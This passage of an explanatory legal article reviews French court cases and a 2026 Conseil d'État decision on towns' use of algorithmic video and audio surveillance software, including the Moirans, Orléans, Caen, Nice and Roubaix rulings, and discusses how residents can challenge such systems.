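Delescluse and Conerardy describe several other documents that may help. The prefect publishes camera authorisations, and the town hall must keep a public list of them. A town's application to the prefect must describe how it will transmit, record and process the images, and include the impact assessment if the town has written one. The town must also keep a register of its data processing that states the purpose of each operation. A register that lists the cameras but not the analysis would support the argument that the town never set a purpose for the analysis.

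Proving that a town uses the software is likely to be the hardest step. The Grenoble judges had the record of the CNIL's inspection. A resident elsewhere can complain to the CNIL, but it may not carry out an inspection, and if it does, the findings may favour the town. In a case before the Tribunal administratif de Lille (2023), Roubaix stated that the CNIL had inspected its camera system that April and found no breach, and the applicants did not contradict this.

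### The other routes

Before the Moirans ruling, opponents of surveillance software had tried several other kinds of court action, with mixed results.

| Place | Type of action | Filed | Decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | Request to end an existing contract | 3 December 2020 | 2 June 2023 | Dismissed |
| Cœur Côte Fleurie | Urgent application | 20 November 2023 | 22 November 2023 | Order to erase data |
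| Nice | Urgent application | 20 November 2023 | 23 November 2023 | Dismissed |
| Roubaix | Urgent application | 20 November 2023 | 29 November 2023 | Dismissed |
| Orléans | Challenge to a new contract | 12 December 2021 | 12 July 2024 | Contract annulled |
| Moirans | Annulment of a revealed decision | 5 August 2021 | 24 January 2025 | Decision annulled, order to stop |

La Quadrature du Net first tried the approach that later worked in Moirans against Marseille. The city had signed a contract for "intelligent" video surveillance with the company SNEF in November 2018, and in January 2020 the association and the Ligue des droits de l'Homme asked the court to annul the decision to install the system. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh's *Requête d'appel*, a judge refused that March to suspend the decision because the applicants had given no specific evidence to suggest that it was separate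 from the decision to sign the contract, and the court dismissed the annulment action in May.

Marseille's contract openly included analysis software, unlike the Moirans contract, so the judge saw no decision separate from the purchase. A town that describes the software clearly in its contract is therefore harder to challenge this way, even though it has been more open with its residents.

La Quadrature du Net then asked Marseille to terminate the contract and, when the city did not reply, challenged this implied refusal in court. An outsider can bring this kind of action long after the two-month deadline for challenging the contract itself, but can use few arguments. The Tribunal administratif de Marseille (2023) listed three: that legislation requires the authority to end the contract, that the contract has a defect so serious that a judge would have to raise it unprompted, or that continuing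 the contract is manifestly contrary to the general interest.

The court found none of these. The city had paused the project in September 2020, at the design stage, and said it was only testing the system on about fifty cameras cut off from its main network. The judges held that even if the data processing was manifestly excessive, continuing the contract at that point was not manifestly contrary to the general interest. They could therefore dismiss the case without deciding whether the surveillance was lawful.

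On appeal, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argued that fifty working cameras showed that the contract was not suspended. He also argued that the contract's purpose was unlawful and that the judges should have raised this themselves. The appeal was still pending when the association reported on its victory in Orléans.

That victory came from challenging a contract early. Orléans signed an agreement with the company Sensivic on 12 October 2021 to test microphones in the street, and La Quadrature du Net filed its case exactly two months later. According to the Tribunal administratif d'Orléans (2024), the devices cut sound into samples of about ten milliseconds and compared these with sounds such as breaking glass, bangs and screams. If one matched, the nearest linked camera turned towards the noise and an operator received an alert. The city argued that the devices only perceived vibrations, but the court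 found that the system processed personal data because the operator could use the camera to identify people near the noise.

The judges accepted for the sake of argument that the system might be useful to the mayor's policing, but held that it was not necessary. They annulled the agreement because its purpose was to put an unlawful system in place. They did not order the city to stop, because it had already disconnected the microphones from its cameras in October 2022.

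According to La Quadrature du Net's *First victory in court against AI-powered audio surveillance*, the ruling also shows that an association can challenge such a contract in court, after authorities such as Marseille had used the restrictive rules on public contracts to avoid scrutiny. The main advantage for the applicant is that the contract describes the system, so there is less to prove. But someone has to discover the contract and file a challenge within two months of its proper publication.

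### The urgent applications of November 2023

The three urgent applications followed a Disclose article of 14 November 2023 about police use of BriefCam. The applicants included the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, the Syndicat de la magistrature, the union federation Solidaires and the Association de défense des libertés constitutionnelles, but not La Quadrature du Net. In an urgent application (*référé-liberté*), a single judge can stop a serious and manifestly unlawful breach of a fundamental freedom. The applicants have to show that the matter is urgent, and the law gives the judge 48 hours to rule.

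The applicants succeeded only against Cœur Côte Fleurie, a group of communes around Deauville in Normandy. The authority had boasted in a press release that it had installed BriefCam in 2016 and used it daily to advance investigations. It filed no defence and sent nobody to the hearing, so the applicants' description of the software went unchallenged. The judge at the Tribunal administratif de Caen (2023) applied the Law Enforcement Directive, as the Grenoble court later did. He found that the authority was using the system outside any legal framework, and that nobody had shown, or even claimed, that less intrusive means would not work.

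He gave the authority five days to erase the personal data in its file, except for one copy to be placed with the CNIL. The applicants had also asked him to order an immediate end to the use of the software, but his order does not explicitly require this.

In Nice, the applicants relied mainly on Disclose's reporting. The city replied that it had tested BriefCam at the Euro 2016 football tournament and the 2019 carnival but no longer used it. It produced an email from a deputy head of its IT department. The judge at the Tribunal administratif de Nice (2023) held that the applicants had not proved the city was currently using facial recognition. He added that merely owning software with other functions did not necessarily make people identifiable. He ordered the applicants to pay the city 3,000 euros in costs.

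Roubaix, which had 470 surveillance cameras, admitted using BriefCam, but said it did so only to look for number plates in recordings when police or prosecutors asked, and only 23 times in the past year. The applicants argued that the judge should assess the program by everything it could do. He instead assessed how the town used it, and concluded that this use did not amount to processing personal data under the directive.

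That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the definitions the judge had just quoted. They cover anyone who can be identified indirectly, and a number plate can be traced to the vehicle's registered holder. The judge also relied on a letter in which a reseller said that face detection was disabled, although the applicants had complained about searches by clothing, sex and movement as well. The Grenoble court later took a broader view of what counts as personal data.

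The losing side could appeal each of these orders to the Conseil d'État, and an urgent applications judge orders only provisional measures. The Caen order is therefore weak authority for a case elsewhere. An urgent application makes sense for a resident who has solid proof that a town is using the software, ideally from the town's own statements. Someone with only a press report would do better to request documents first, even if the annulment action then takes years.

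### Whether a town could cure the defect

A first-instance judgment does not bind other courts, so a judge in Reims or Brest could disagree with the Grenoble ruling. The Tribunal administratif de Grenoble (2025) marked its judgment "C+", a code that French administrative courts use for decisions of some wider legal interest. The Nice judge gave the same code to his order dismissing the BriefCam case there.

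Another town can make the ruling harder for residents to use against it by adopting the written purposes and safeguards that Moirans lacked. A court could still find them inadequate, but the town would no longer lose simply because it had none.

The resident would then need one of the arguments that the Grenoble judges left undecided, for example that no law lets municipal police make such searches. The Orléans judgment would help because it found the system unnecessary, a defect that better paperwork would not fix. But that case concerned microphones, and a town could argue that searching recordings after an offence is easier to justify than listening to a street all day.

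### The Conseil d'État's decision on Nice

A year after the Moirans ruling, the Conseil d'État gave residents a stronger argument. Nice wanted to use an algorithm that would continuously analyse camera images, detect vehicles parked illegally outside schools during opening hours, and alert the municipal police. In an opinion of 15 May 2025, the CNIL concluded that current law did not permit this, and the city asked the Conseil d'État to annul that part of the opinion.

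The Conseil d'État (2026) rejected the request on 30 January 2026, in decision no. 506370. Nice relied on Article L. 251-2 of the Internal Security Code, which lists the purposes for which authorities may film the street. The judges held that the article permits camera systems but, because it does not mention algorithms, does not authorise systematic, automated analysis of images from public spaces. They added that no other provision does. Nice denied that the software was "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but this made no difference to the ruling.

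Nice limited its processing to a defined purpose, a limited place and fixed hours, which Moirans did not, but it still lost before the Conseil d'État because Parliament had not authorised the processing. This suggests that a town can't make up for a missing law by writing its own rules to limit how it uses the software. French lower courts are not formally bound by the Conseil d'État's reasoning in other cases, but they usually follow it.

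The facts nevertheless differed considerably from those in Moirans. Nice wanted to detect parked vehicles live, while Moirans searched recordings, including with filters based on descriptions of people. Nice was also suing the regulator, the CNIL, so the judges had to decide whether it had read the law correctly, not whether a town had infringed a resident's privacy. They did not mention the Moirans judgment or discuss the safeguards that were decisive in that case.

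A resident could still argue that the decision covers BriefCam. The judges described the software in Nice as working in real time, but they worded the rule more generally, to cover images collected in public spaces, which could include recordings. A town would reply that searching two hours of footage after a particular incident is not systematic analysis. This reply is weaker if the town's software processes every recording in advance.

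The decision is less useful against searches that police or prosecutors request. The CNIL finds a legal basis for some of these in the Code of Criminal Procedure, which the Conseil d'État did not discuss. A resident could cite the court's remark that no other provision authorises such processing, but that one sentence, in a case about parking, probably did not settle whether the Code authorises these searches.

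The heading of *Nice*, an English summary published by the Conseil d'État, refers to algorithmic processing of CCTV images in general. Residents would do better to quote the decision, which limits the point to systematic, automated analysis.

### Legislation for the Olympics

Parliament can provide the missing authorisation, as it did for a limited trial in the Olympics law of 19 May 2023. The law allowed software to detect certain events live on camera images to protect large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings. Nice had bought a different program, Wintics, for this trial. At the Caen hearing, a lawyer for the applicants cited the trial against Cœur Côte Fleurie, arguing that Parliament's permission covered only the Games and that the authority had been using BriefCam for years without any such permission.

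The trial ran until March 2025, and the government sought to extend it to the end of 2027 through its legislation for the 2030 Winter Olympics. An extension on the same terms would not help a town in Moirans's position, because it would cover live detection at big events, not everyday searches of recordings.

In May 2026, Delescluse and Conerardy still gave mayors much the same advice as the CNIL had in 2024 on detecting offences automatically and on searching recordings in response to judicial requests. They added that, for those searches, a town should stay within the terms of the request, give access only to named staff and log each use.
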